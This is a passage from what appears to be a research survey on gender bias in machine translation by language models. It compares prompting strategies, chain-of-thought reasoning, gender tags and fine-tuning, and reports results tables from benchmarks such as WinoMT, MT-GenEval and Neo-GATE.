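The comparison also favors the chosen examples. In each example, the translator had to assign a gender to the person without a pronoun, and the researchers tried several ways of doing this. They reported the best one for the chosen examples, but only random assignment for the random examples. The benefits also varied by occupation, with Delta G falling for therapists and sheriffs but rising for farmers and veterinarians.

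Small models still overlook pronouns when the prompt is a plain request to translate. Manna and colleagues found in 2026 that neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever translated "mechanic" as the feminine *la meccanica*, whatever the pronoun.

### Explanations, examples and reasoning compared

Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, tested several prompts on one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each prompt contained five worked examples. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT:

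| Examples taken from | Addition to the prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | None | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| TED talks | None | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| TED talks | Explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Invented sentences | None | 46.6% | 49.8% |
| Invented sentences | Long reasoning | 55.2% | 60.6% |
| Invented sentences | Short reasoning | 58.8% | 65.0% |

The general explanation of gender bias covered how English and the target language differ and the kinds of clue that reveal a person's gender, with an instruction to choose a gender at random where there was no clue. Adding this explanation to the same examples made no difference in Catalan and raised the score by 0.7 points in Spanish.

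The invented examples imitated WinoMT and mostly reversed its stereotypes, as in "The doctor congratulated the nurse saying his assistance was great". They did not raise accuracy by themselves either, though they reduced delta G in Catalan from 25.9 to 15.6. Flan-T5 had improved with random examples in Spanish but not in German, so examples alone do not reliably help.

Accuracy rose only when the examples also showed the reasoning that leads to the right form, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The long version had five numbered steps: find the people, find the pronouns, match them, note each person's gender and translate. The short version put all of this on one line. For the sentence about the doctor who needs help, such a line would be:

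"her" → the doctor → female → *la doctora*

The short version raised accuracy over the ordinary few-shot prompt by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 points in Spanish. Delta G fell from 25.9 to 8.4 in Catalan and from 23.7 to 9.7 in Spanish.

The reasoning made a small chat model about as accurate as systems built only for translation. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, scored 60.9% in Catalan and 67.2% in Spanish, and Google Translate scored 57.1% and 70.9%. But the invented examples have the same structure as the test sentences, with two people and one pronoun. The improvement was smaller on sentences from TED talks, where the clues are more varied. This kind of reasoning also needs the text to contain a clue about gender.

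### Requests for fair and inclusive French

General requests have done little for non-binary people. For *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) compiled 2,418 pairs of English and French sentences about 62 occupations. Each sentence has masculine, feminine and inclusive versions. The inclusive English version uses singular "they" where it has a pronoun, and the French one uses forms such as the pronoun *iel* and the noun *ingénieur.e* ("engineer").

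They tested four models with a plain request and with two additions. The "moral" addition was "You are a translation model without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly." The "linguistic" addition listed French inclusive forms. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences came out with at least one inclusive form:

| | Plain | Moral | Linguistic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
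| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

The best result is success on 11% of the sentences. This measure is slightly unfair, because five of the thirteen sentences for each occupation have the same English wording in the masculine, feminine and inclusive versions, so nothing in them shows that the reference translation is inclusive. But even if all 86 successes were among the other 496 sentences, the rate would be only 17%.

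The wording of the linguistic addition probably lowered the counts as well. It restricted inclusive forms to cases where someone explicitly requested them, and the translation request that followed did not call for them. Jourdan and colleagues also had to instruct the models to use ordinary masculine or feminine forms otherwise, because the models had begun to use neutral language in every sentence once the prompt mentioned it.

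A more basic problem was that models treated singular "they" as plural, an error that information about the French forms cannot correct. Gemma 2 usually translated "they" with a plural pronoun such as *ils*, and still did so in nearly half the cases when the prompt contained the additions.

With the prompt additions, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B used feminine job titles less often, while Llama 3.1 8B used them slightly more often. With the moral addition, Llama 3.3 70B's BLEU score also fell by 5.5 points on sentences about men and 6.4 points on sentences about women, which widened the gap between the two.

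### Stating the gender

Results are much better when the prompt specifies the gender that the source sentence leaves open. An early study, *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), gave Llama 2 70B eight examples with both masculine and feminine translations, then asked for both versions of each test sentence. The test sentences were short and did not specify gender, such as "I have friends who are orphans". Measured against feminine references, the feminine versions scored more than ten BLEU points above the output of NLLB, which produced only one translation per sentence.

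The method worked less well on sentences that specify a person's gender, for which both versions should use the same correct form. In Spanish, the masculine versions had the right gender in 49.4% of cases and the feminine versions in only 34.2%. In German, the figures were 70.6% and 52.4%. Llama 2 apparently sometimes followed the request for a feminine version instead of the gender given in the source. In some cases, it also returned only one translation or none.

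Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, instead stated a gender for each person. In their format, the prompt for the sentence about the doctor would include "for the doctor, use she/her; for the nurse, use he/him". They first tried the idea on TED talk sentences whose translation depends on the speaker's gender, as "I'm tired" can be *estoy cansado* or *estoy cansada*. For these, they noted only that the speaker is male or female.

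| Gender accuracy | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, no gender stated | 54.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, gender stated | 96.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, no gender stated | 54.8% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, gender stated | 94.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| NLLB 600M, fine-tuned separately for each gender | 86.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% |

A model can only guess the gender without the note. When given the note, both language models did better than the fine-tuned NLLB. But NLLB is far smaller, so the table doesn't show that prompting is better than training in general. General quality did not suffer, and ChatGPT's COMET scores rose by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

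The accuracy figures are somewhat too high because they cover only words that match a reference translation. Lee and colleagues checked this by using a language model to judge all the translations of GATE, a set of sentences with up to three people of unknown gender. By this measure, 94.7% of ChatGPT's translations that matched the references used the stated gender, compared with 79.9% of those that did not match.

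Stating the gender helps even when the source already reveals it. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports results on the part of MT-GenEval where the clue is in the preceding sentence:

| What the model received | Strict gender accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0% |
| The sentence and an instruction written by the model itself | 60.7% |
| The sentence and the text around it | 67.5% |
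| The sentence and an explicit instruction | 72.9% |

"Strict" means that a translation must contain a word in the correct gender. The original MT-GenEval check rejects a translation only if it contains a word in the wrong gender, so an empty output would pass every time, and the untranslated English would pass at least 90% of the time. However, the strict check can reject a correct translation that uses a synonym missing from the reference.

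The explicit instruction was more effective than the text from which a reader would learn the gender. Even when the sentence itself contained the clue, restating it as a direct instruction raised strict accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2%. Models therefore do not always use the clues in a text, and such an instruction partly makes up for this.

### Inferring the gender first

Few users will write a note about every person in a text, but a model can produce the notes when the source contains the necessary clues. Lee and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on the same part of MT-GenEval. In the worked examples, each translation began with a sentence that named the person and the gender inferred from the text. These are the accuracies for women, averaged over Spanish, French and Italian:

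| | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.8% |
| Worked examples | 81.7% |
| Worked examples with inference | 84.9% |
| Gender stated in the prompt | 88.4% |

The examples accounted for about half of the gain over the plain prompt, and the inference added roughly three points more. The stated genders in the last row came from a parser and a list of gendered words, which suggests that a separate program or model might infer gender better than the translating model does while translating.

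Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, separated the two tasks. They used English sentences from WinoBias, one of the sources of WinoMT, in which a pronoun settles one person's gender. A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, first received the sentence, three solved examples and an unfinished statement such as "In this context, the gender of 'carpenter' is". The researchers completed the statement once with "male" and once with "female", and calculated the perplexity of each ending:

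perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the ending, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding text. A lower perplexity means the ending is more likely under the model, so the method picks the gender with the lower value. It was right in 99.34% of cases.

The second step passes this gender to the translating model in one of two ways. A tag changes the sentence itself, to "The carpenter (female) built the attendant a desk", and a program removes any leftover tag from the translation. The alternative is an instruction in words: "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'". Tran and colleagues tested both on three Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They also supplied the wrong gender on purpose. The table shows average COMET scores for the five models:

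| | German | Italian | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gender supplied | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| Correct tag | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Correct instruction | 82.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Wrong tag | 81.9 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Wrong instruction | 81.0 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 83.6 |

Tags raised the score in 18 of the 20 model-language combinations, and instructions raised it in 14. Most of the cases without improvement involved the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which may have had trouble interpreting the added information.

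The gains are small, and COMET measures general quality rather than gender. Its score can change when a gender form is corrected, but it doesn't show how many forms became correct, and metrics of this type tend to favor masculine forms. Tran and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.3 70B compare the translations. It rated the ones made with gender information as better more often than the ones made without it, by 18 to 40 percentage points. This is better evidence of an improvement, but the same model had also inferred the genders.

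Specifying the wrong gender lowered COMET scores more than specifying the correct one raised them. Averaged over all models and languages, a wrong instruction lowered COMET by 1.3 points, while a correct one raised it by 0.2. Wrong tags lowered it by 0.7 points, and correct tags raised it by 0.4.

The method infers gender with over 99% accuracy on these sentences, so such errors are rare, but it can only label a person "male" or "female". For the nurse in the doctor's sentence, it would have to choose a label without any clue and would pass a stereotype or a guess to the translating model as fact. A safer version would also allow "unknown", and the prompt would then request neutral wording or both forms for that person.

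### Several people in one sentence

Notes about one person can change the gender of another. Lee and colleagues tested this on WinoMT. They assigned the person without a pronoun the opposite gender to the other person's and compared three prompts. These are ChatGPT's accuracies in Spanish:

| | Person with the pronoun | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| No gender stated | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| Gender stated for the other person only | 39.2% | 93.9% |
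| Gender stated for both | 84.3% | 91.1% |

A prompt saying only that the nurse is a man may therefore make the doctor male in the translation too, even though "her" refers to the doctor. Stating both genders largely solves the problem in Spanish. It works less well in Italian, with 63.2% for the person the pronoun refers to and 74.5% for the other.

Training can cause the same interference. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of NLLB fine-tuned for people of known gender. It had learned to extend one person's gender to everyone in the sentence. In Spanish, its accuracy for the person with the pronoun rose from 72.0% to 91.2%, but the share of cases in which it gave the other person the opposite gender fell from 34.0% to 3.0%.

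Models get women's gender wrong more often than men's. On GATE, ChatGPT followed a stated masculine gender in at least 96% of cases in Spanish, French and Italian. It followed a stated feminine gender in 92.3% of cases in Spanish, 81.0% in French and 77.9% in Italian. In sentences with two people, models did worse when the genders differed, by up to 24.2 points for women. These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

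### Wording and translation quality

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect accuracy. In Sant and colleagues' long reasoning prompt, replacing "agent" with "human entity" lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in Catalan and 1.1 in Spanish. Replacing the prompt's five steps with a single line changed accuracy by about four points in each language. The researchers found the best prompt by trial and error on WinoMT and report its main result on the same test, so part of its advantage may be specific to WinoMT's sentences.

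Prompt wording can also distort the measurement of bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), which did not involve translation, compared the probabilities that models assigned to English pronouns under different prompts. When the prompt made it obvious that the task was about gender bias, the models shifted from "he" towards "they" and, to a lesser extent, "she". A model may likewise produce more balanced translations in a test that mentions bias than in everyday use, where prompts don't mention it.

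The effect on translation quality depends on the prompt. In tests by Lee and colleagues, stating genders in the prompt left quality about the same or improved it. The short reasoning prompt used by Sant and colleagues lowered quality on general text, most of which doesn't call for reasoning about gender. On one set of about 1,000 sentences, BLEU fell from 29.9 to 28.4 in Catalan and from 22.9 to 21.8 in Spanish, and COMET fell by 1 to 1.5 points.

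## What training and prompting each change in the model

A model may translate "mechanic" as the masculine *il meccanico* even when the pronoun "she" shows that the mechanic is a woman. This error has two possible causes. The model's default for mechanics may be so strongly masculine that an ordinary pronoun cannot outweigh it, or the model may give pronouns too little weight. A plain accuracy score does not distinguish between these causes, and training and prompting affect them differently.

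### A simple model of defaults and cues

A formula makes the distinction easier to follow. It is only an illustration, and language models do not literally calculate this way. Let p be the probability that a model chooses the feminine form for a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·c

The left side is the log-odds of a feminine form, which are zero when both forms are equally likely. The default, b, gives the log-odds for a role when the text holds no information about gender. The cue, c, is positive for a word like "she" and negative for "he", and w is the weight the model gives to the cue. Here are some examples:

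| Situation | b | w·c | Chance of a feminine form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Feminine cue | −2 | +3 | 73% |
| Feminine cue with half the weight | −2 | +1.5 | 38% |
| Weaker masculine default, no cue | −0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| Weaker masculine default, feminine cue | −0.5 | +3 | 92% |

Data curation can change both b and w, because both come from training. A prompt does not change the trained model, so in this simple picture it can only supply c.

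The same cue has very different effects across roles. Suppose b, the log-odds of a feminine form without the cue, is −5 for a mechanic and −1 for a librarian. A cue worth +3 raises the chance of a feminine form from 1% to 12% for the mechanic and from 27% to 88% for the librarian, so the gap between them grows from 26 to 76 points. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) reports a similar effect in real translations, comparing models that translate single sentences with models that also receive the surrounding text. Context raised accuracy for women by about 30 percentage points in both German and French, but widened the gap between women in stereotypically female jobs and women in stereotypically male ones.

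Research on other tasks supports treating a model's default and the cues in its prompt as adding together in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked it yes-or-no questions. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fit the persona as a starting value plus the evidence from the examples, with each new example adding less than the one before. On data left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. The experiments did not involve translation or gender.

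A prompt can change w, the weight a model gives to a text, as well as supply c. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer under both instructions in about 90% of cases after fine-tuning, and in about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt instead.

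When questions required an extra step of reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply with worked examples in the prompt but only mildly after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that controls whether it relies on the statement in the prompt or on its own knowledge. Setting this direction by hand made a model with general instruction training use the intended source in 73% of cases, but it never worked in the purely pretrained model unless the prompt contained examples.

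How much context affects a model's answer can also depend on the person named. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that gender-biased contexts influenced a model's answers to different degrees for stereotypically masculine and feminine names.

### Prior Bias

Manna and colleagues measured a translation model's default gender separately from its use of gender cues. They replaced the gendered pronouns in WinoMT with "they", so that "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" ended with "because they needed to cut their hair". The rewritten sentences have no correct gender, so the measure, Prior Bias, captures only the default. It is the split between masculine and feminine forms in the translations, excluding those in which the software detects no gender.

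The study compared TowerBase with Llama 2 and TowerInstruct on translation from English into Italian. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further pretraining on ordinary text and translated sentence pairs, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase fine-tuned on translation instructions. All three have 7 billion parameters and are decoder-only, which means they process the source and the translation as one continuous text.

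| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine forms when there is no cue | 14.7% | 14.4% | 24.8% |
| Accuracy for women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy for men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Both sentences of a "he"/"she" pair correct | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |

Further pretraining on translations made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on instructions weakened the masculine default and nearly tripled the share of correct pairs. Pairs are a good test of w because both translations can be correct only if the pronoun outweighs the default for that job.

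Putting these figures into the formula gives an estimate of how much each change contributed. Among translations with a detectable gender, "she" led to a feminine form in about 26% of cases for Llama 2 and 60% for TowerInstruct. The default rose from −1.8 to −1.1, and the effect of "she" grew from +0.7 to +1.5. The new default alone would have raised the 26% to about 40%, so more than half of the improvement came from better use of the pronoun. The estimate is rough because it treats all occupations as one and assumes that undetectable forms are equally common for men and women.

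The weaker default also explains why accuracy for men fell. Giving more weight to pronouns should improve accuracy for both men and women, but shifting the default towards feminine forms improves it for women and reduces it for men.

The share of correct pairs involving jobs that people associate with women also fell, from 73% for Llama 2 to 50% for TowerInstruct. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), an earlier study of older translation models, concluded that feminine pronouns affect the translation only for stereotypically female jobs. In the formula, the default for those jobs is closer to zero, so even a lightly weighted pronoun can outweigh it.

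Manna and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In two parts of the network that responded strongly to "she", attention to the pronoun was 0.11 and 0.12 in Llama 2, 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came from the further pretraining, which had not improved the translations. The researchers suggest that pretraining helped the model find the pronoun, but only instruction tuning taught it to use the pronoun when translating. The evidence is limited because attention to a word does not prove that the word affected the translation, and the comparison covered only 195 correctly translated pairs per model.

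The instruction data was not curated for gender, and the study does not show which part of it helped. The large models had no clear advantage over older ones such as mBART, which got 38.5% of the pairs right.

Other kinds of training can also change which gender a model uses by default. Murillo and colleagues tested translation from Basque with Llama 3.1 and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. In translations into Spanish, the correlation between the gender of the job titles and real employment figures was 0.07 for Llama 3.1 and 0.27 for Latxa at 8 billion parameters, and 0.22 and 0.41 at 70 billion. Latxa still used masculine forms more often overall, and part of the change may simply reflect more accurate interpretation of Basque job titles.

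### Whether prompts remove the default

Three studies have looked closely at whether prompts remove bias or only override it. All three used English multiple-choice tasks rather than translation, so their evidence about translation is indirect.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two workers a pronoun refers to. Grammar and meaning allow only one answer in half of the 3,160 sentences, and the other half are ambiguous, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late". For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model picked that occupation for "he" and for "she". The bias score is the average size of this difference, and zero is ideal. They first measured bias without a task prompt, by comparing the probabilities of the two occupations as the next words. They then measured it by asking the model a question, with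 or without worked examples.

| | Ambiguous sentences | Unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no prompt | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, question | 48.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, question and examples | 45.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, no prompt | 38.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, question | 17.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, question and examples | 19.6 | 2.8 |

The smaller model behaved much as the formula predicts. Prompting helped it use the clues in unambiguous sentences but left its bias in ambiguous ones almost unchanged. In the larger model, prompting also cut the bias in ambiguous sentences by about half, so a prompt can weaken a default even when the text contains no clue.

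Sivakumar and colleagues compared each model's bias for each occupation before and after prompting. The correlation was at least 0.94 for all four models, and at least 0.97 with chain-of-thought prompts. They concluded that bias in a pretrained model transfers to the prompted model.

A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but it doesn't measure how strongly they lean. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. When Llama 3 70B received a question, its overall bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9, with a correlation of 0.94, so the prompt made the stereotypes much weaker but largely preserved their pattern.

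The researchers used the same measures to compare versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with and without instruction tuning. With tuning, overall bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. These changes are modest, so instruction tuning does not automatically produce the improvement seen in TowerInstruct. TowerInstruct's instructions were about translation, which may have mattered.

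Some prompts changed the pattern itself by reversing the usual stereotypes before the question, with sentences such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women." This lowered the overall bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 9.3 and turned the correlation negative, at −0.47. A version with "all" instead of "most" overcorrected, and accuracy on stereotypical roles fell from 98.4% to 80.5%. In Falcon, the correlation was still 0.87 with the "all" version. Such sentences counter the default without altering the model, so the default returns when they are removed from the prompt.

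### Prompts that make models evasive

A model can also appear fairer because it avoids giving an answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, used BBQ, a set of questions about many social groups in which "unknown" is always one of the options. It is the right answer when the text gives no clue and the wrong one when the text settles the matter. They tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. These are the results for one that adds a short phrase intended to draw on what the model knows about bias:

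| | No clue, correct | Clue, correct | Clue, answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 44.9% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, added phrase | 57.7% | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, added phrase | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |

The phrase made Mistral answer "unknown" in most cases, whether or not the text contained the answer. The standard bias score does not show this failure. For questions with a clue, it is

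bias score = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

Mistral's score improved from 4.7% to 3.1%, but its share of correct answers fell by 60 percentage points. Removing the "unknown" option did not fully solve the problem, as Mistral was then correct in 66.4% of cases with the added phrase, compared with 87.8% without it. In the formula, the phrase seems to have reduced w, which a translator would want to increase.

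The models also had trouble recognising bias. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether answers were biased, it wrongly labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. A general request to avoid bias depends on the model's ability to recognise it, which may be one reason such requests do so little for translation. In translation, a model can also evade the choice of gender by using neutral wording needlessly, a problem that Jourdan and colleagues had to guard against in French. Tests such as mGeNTE can detect this.

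### Chain-of-thought prompts inside the model

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens inside a model when a prompt adds "Let's think step by step". The study gave five models questions about gender from four English benchmarks. None of the questions contained enough information to determine an answer, so "unknown" was always correct.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On the BBQ benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 94.8% for Mistral 7B and from 43.2% to 76.1% for Llama 3 8B. But on SocioEconomicQA, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 68.1% for QwQ, a reasoning model.

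This is consistent with the large gains that Sant and colleagues achieved with reasoning in translation. Reasoning can make a cue count for more in the formula, but Pearman and colleagues' questions contained no cue.

The researchers compared attention to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words in three Qwen models, including QwQ. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall, but some parts of the network still strongly favored one kind of word before a biased answer. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that predict from a model's activations whether it will choose the stereotypical answer, the anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Most probes were highly accurate with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally made the probes less accurate for Qwen 7B and QwQ, but more accurate for Qwen 32B.

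Pearman and colleagues conclude that reasoning corrects only the model's surface behavior and leaves gender bias in its internal representations. The probes are weak evidence for this, because a model about to answer "unknown" has to represent that choice somewhere, and a probe could predict the choice even if the model had no bias. The researchers also caution that data leakage may have inflated the probes' results and that the link between attention and biased answers is disputed.

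The researchers found explicitly biased statements in the models' written reasoning only on SocioEconomicQA, the one benchmark published after the models' training data ended. They suspect the models had learned to respond carefully to the three familiar benchmarks. WinoMT dates from 2019, so current translation models may have seen it in training too, which is another reason to interpret their results cautiously.

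A model's output can switch to a new gender while its internal state still encodes the original one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the activations of Llama 2 7B directly, without a prompt, to switch a person's gender. A common method made words of the new gender more probable in 92.6% of cases, but a probe could still identify the original gender in 99.3%. A newer method switched the gender in 99.2% of cases and reduced the probe's success to 63.3%.

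A translation model needs some information about gender to translate "she" as referring to a woman. The aim is to weaken the link between a role and a gender while keeping the link between a pronoun and the person it refers to. Finding gender information with a probe does not show which of these links the probe has detected.

### How training can hide bias

Training does not always change a model's default behavior either. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) measured racial bias in Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless. Explicit bias, which appears when a question is openly about race, fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, where lower is better. Implicit bias, which appears when a model pairs the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant words, rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

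*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measured bias in two small Llama models during alignment training. Explicit bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed about the same. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites further studies with this pattern. None of this work involved translation or training data curated for gender, but it suggests that a developer who trains a model on examples of fair behavior should also test it on ordinary texts that do not mention fairness.

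### When the output is enough

For some users, only the translation matters, whatever happens inside the model. Someone translating a letter about one doctor can state the doctor's gender and check the result. If the gendered forms are correct, the model's default has done no harm. The same holds for a company whose software always supplies each person's correct gender, provided that tests on similar texts show that the model follows it.

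The model's default matters again when neither the text nor the prompt indicates a person's gender. Rescigno and colleagues argue that models actively apply a masculine rule of thumb in such cases, rather than merely lacking information. A prompt that states the speaker's gender doesn't specify the gender of the unnamed engineers and nurses the speaker mentions. In a long document, it may leave most people's gender unspecified.

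A prompt can also override the default by too small a margin. If b is −2 and a cue adds 3, the log-odds are +1, and a misleading detail that subtracts 1.5 would make the masculine form more likely again. Such details are much more common in real texts than in simple test sentences.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that prompts against bias in hiring worked in simple tests but failed when the task included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralising the directions in the models' activations that represented race and gender kept the differences below 2.5% in every setting. That method would need adapting for translation, where a person's gender often has to appear in the output. But the failure of the prompts is a reason to test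 translation prompts on full documents of the kind they will be used for, and to report results separately for the jobs where the model defaults most strongly to one gender.

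## Fine-tuning and prompting compared on gender-neutral output

When an English sentence leaves a person's gender open, a translation should ideally leave it open too. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) argue in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* that preserving this ambiguity avoids misgendering people. A system can preserve it with neutral wording or new word endings, or it can offer several versions and let the user choose. Models rarely do any of this by default, so developers have to fine-tune or prompt them to do it. Researchers have compared the two methods most directly on this task.

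Most of the comparisons use rewriting rather than translation. A model receives an Italian sentence with masculine or feminine forms and has to make it neutral. This takes less training data than translation does, because existing systems produce good, if biased, translations, and one rewriter can correct the output of all of them. But the Italian alone doesn't show whether the English specified a gender, so a rewriter that receives only the Italian would also neutralise references to a woman whom the English calls "she", unless another program first picks out the sentences that need rewriting.

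### New word endings in Italian

The schwa, ə, is one of the most common new endings in Italian. These are some of the forms listed in *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for Italian language models:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Schwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (singular) | il, lo, l' | la, l' | lə |
| "the" (plural) | i, gli | le | lə |
| "a" | un, uno | una, un' | unə |
| "my" (plural) | miei | mie | miə |
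| Ending of "writer" (singular) | -tore | -trice | -torə |

*Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations* (Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño, 2025) uses slightly different rules. Under these rules, *i cittadini devono essere tutelati* ("citizens must be protected") becomes *ə cittadinə devono essere tutelatə*, with *ə* rather than *lə* for "the". *Studente* ("student") stays unchanged because the paper treats it as neutral, whereas Neo-GATE treats it as masculine. Because there is no agreed standard, a model needs to learn which rules to follow.

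Mainardi and colleagues collected 2,278 gendered Italian sentences from MT-GenEval and mGeNTE, and one of the researchers rewrote each by hand with the schwa. None of the English originals specifies a gender by itself, but about two-thirds come from the part of MT-GenEval in which an earlier sentence specifies it. When translating a full document, a model trained on these pairs might therefore remove a gender that the text had established.

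The researchers fine-tuned some models on the pairs and prompted others with worked examples taken from them. They then tested the models on 841 sentences from Neo-GATE. Their main score was coverage-weighted accuracy, the share of all the words listed in the test that the models produced with the new ending.

| | Parameters | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
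| IT5-base | 220 million | – | 0.32 | 66.96 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | – | – | 47.56 |
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | 0 | 0 | 47.20 |
| mT0-base | 580 million | – | 0 | 21.82 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.81 | 23.60 | – |
| Ministral | 8 billion | 16.74 | 30.82 | – |

Fine-tuned IT5 scored more than twice as high as Ministral, the best prompted model, which had 32 examples in its prompt. Coverage was similar, at 84.2% for IT5 and 86.6% for Ministral, so the gap came from accuracy. IT5 put the schwa on 79.6% of the words it covered, while Ministral did so on only 35.6% and usually left the masculine or feminine form in place.

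Gaps in the table make it hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the method. Mainardi and colleagues lacked the computer memory to fine-tune Llama or Ministral, the only two models that could follow the prompts. The three models they tested both ways scored near zero when prompted, so any successful training would have produced a large gain. Fine-tuning also used about 2,000 pairs, while a prompt contained at most 32. Ministral did best with the largest number of examples tested, and a longer prompt might have helped it further. Still, the result shows that a few thousand handwritten pairs can make a small model better at this task than a prompted model 36 times its size.

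Two mistakes were common in ten random outputs from each model. Some models changed only part of a phrase, as in *lə miə amicə tedesca è andatə* ("my German friend went"), where *tedesca* is still feminine. Others added an unnecessary schwa, for example turning *atleta* ("athlete"), which can refer to a man or a woman, into *atletə*. The gender marks in each training sentence were either all masculine or all feminine, so the models had no training examples of changing the forms for one person while leaving another person's unchanged.

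### Neutral wording in standard Italian

Neutral wording needs no new word endings, but it often requires a different sentence structure. For example, *tutti i senatori sono stati informati* ("all the senators have been informed") can become *ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("every member of the Senate has received the information").

In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tested such rewriting on 750 gendered sentences from mGeNTE. They used GPT-4o to classify each output as neutral or not, and BERTScore to check whether it kept the original meaning. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by comparing the vectors that a language model, BERT, assigns to them. Identical texts score 1. Rewrites by professional translators averaged 0.933, and the researchers treated any score above 0.879, one standard deviation below that average,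 as human-level.

Each prompt contained eight worked examples. The instruction was either a single sentence or a long set of guidelines, in Italian or English, which made four prompts in all. The table shows the share of sentences that some of the models neutralised:

| | Average of four prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 73.7–89.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 50.9–57.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.8% | 42.7–54.7% |
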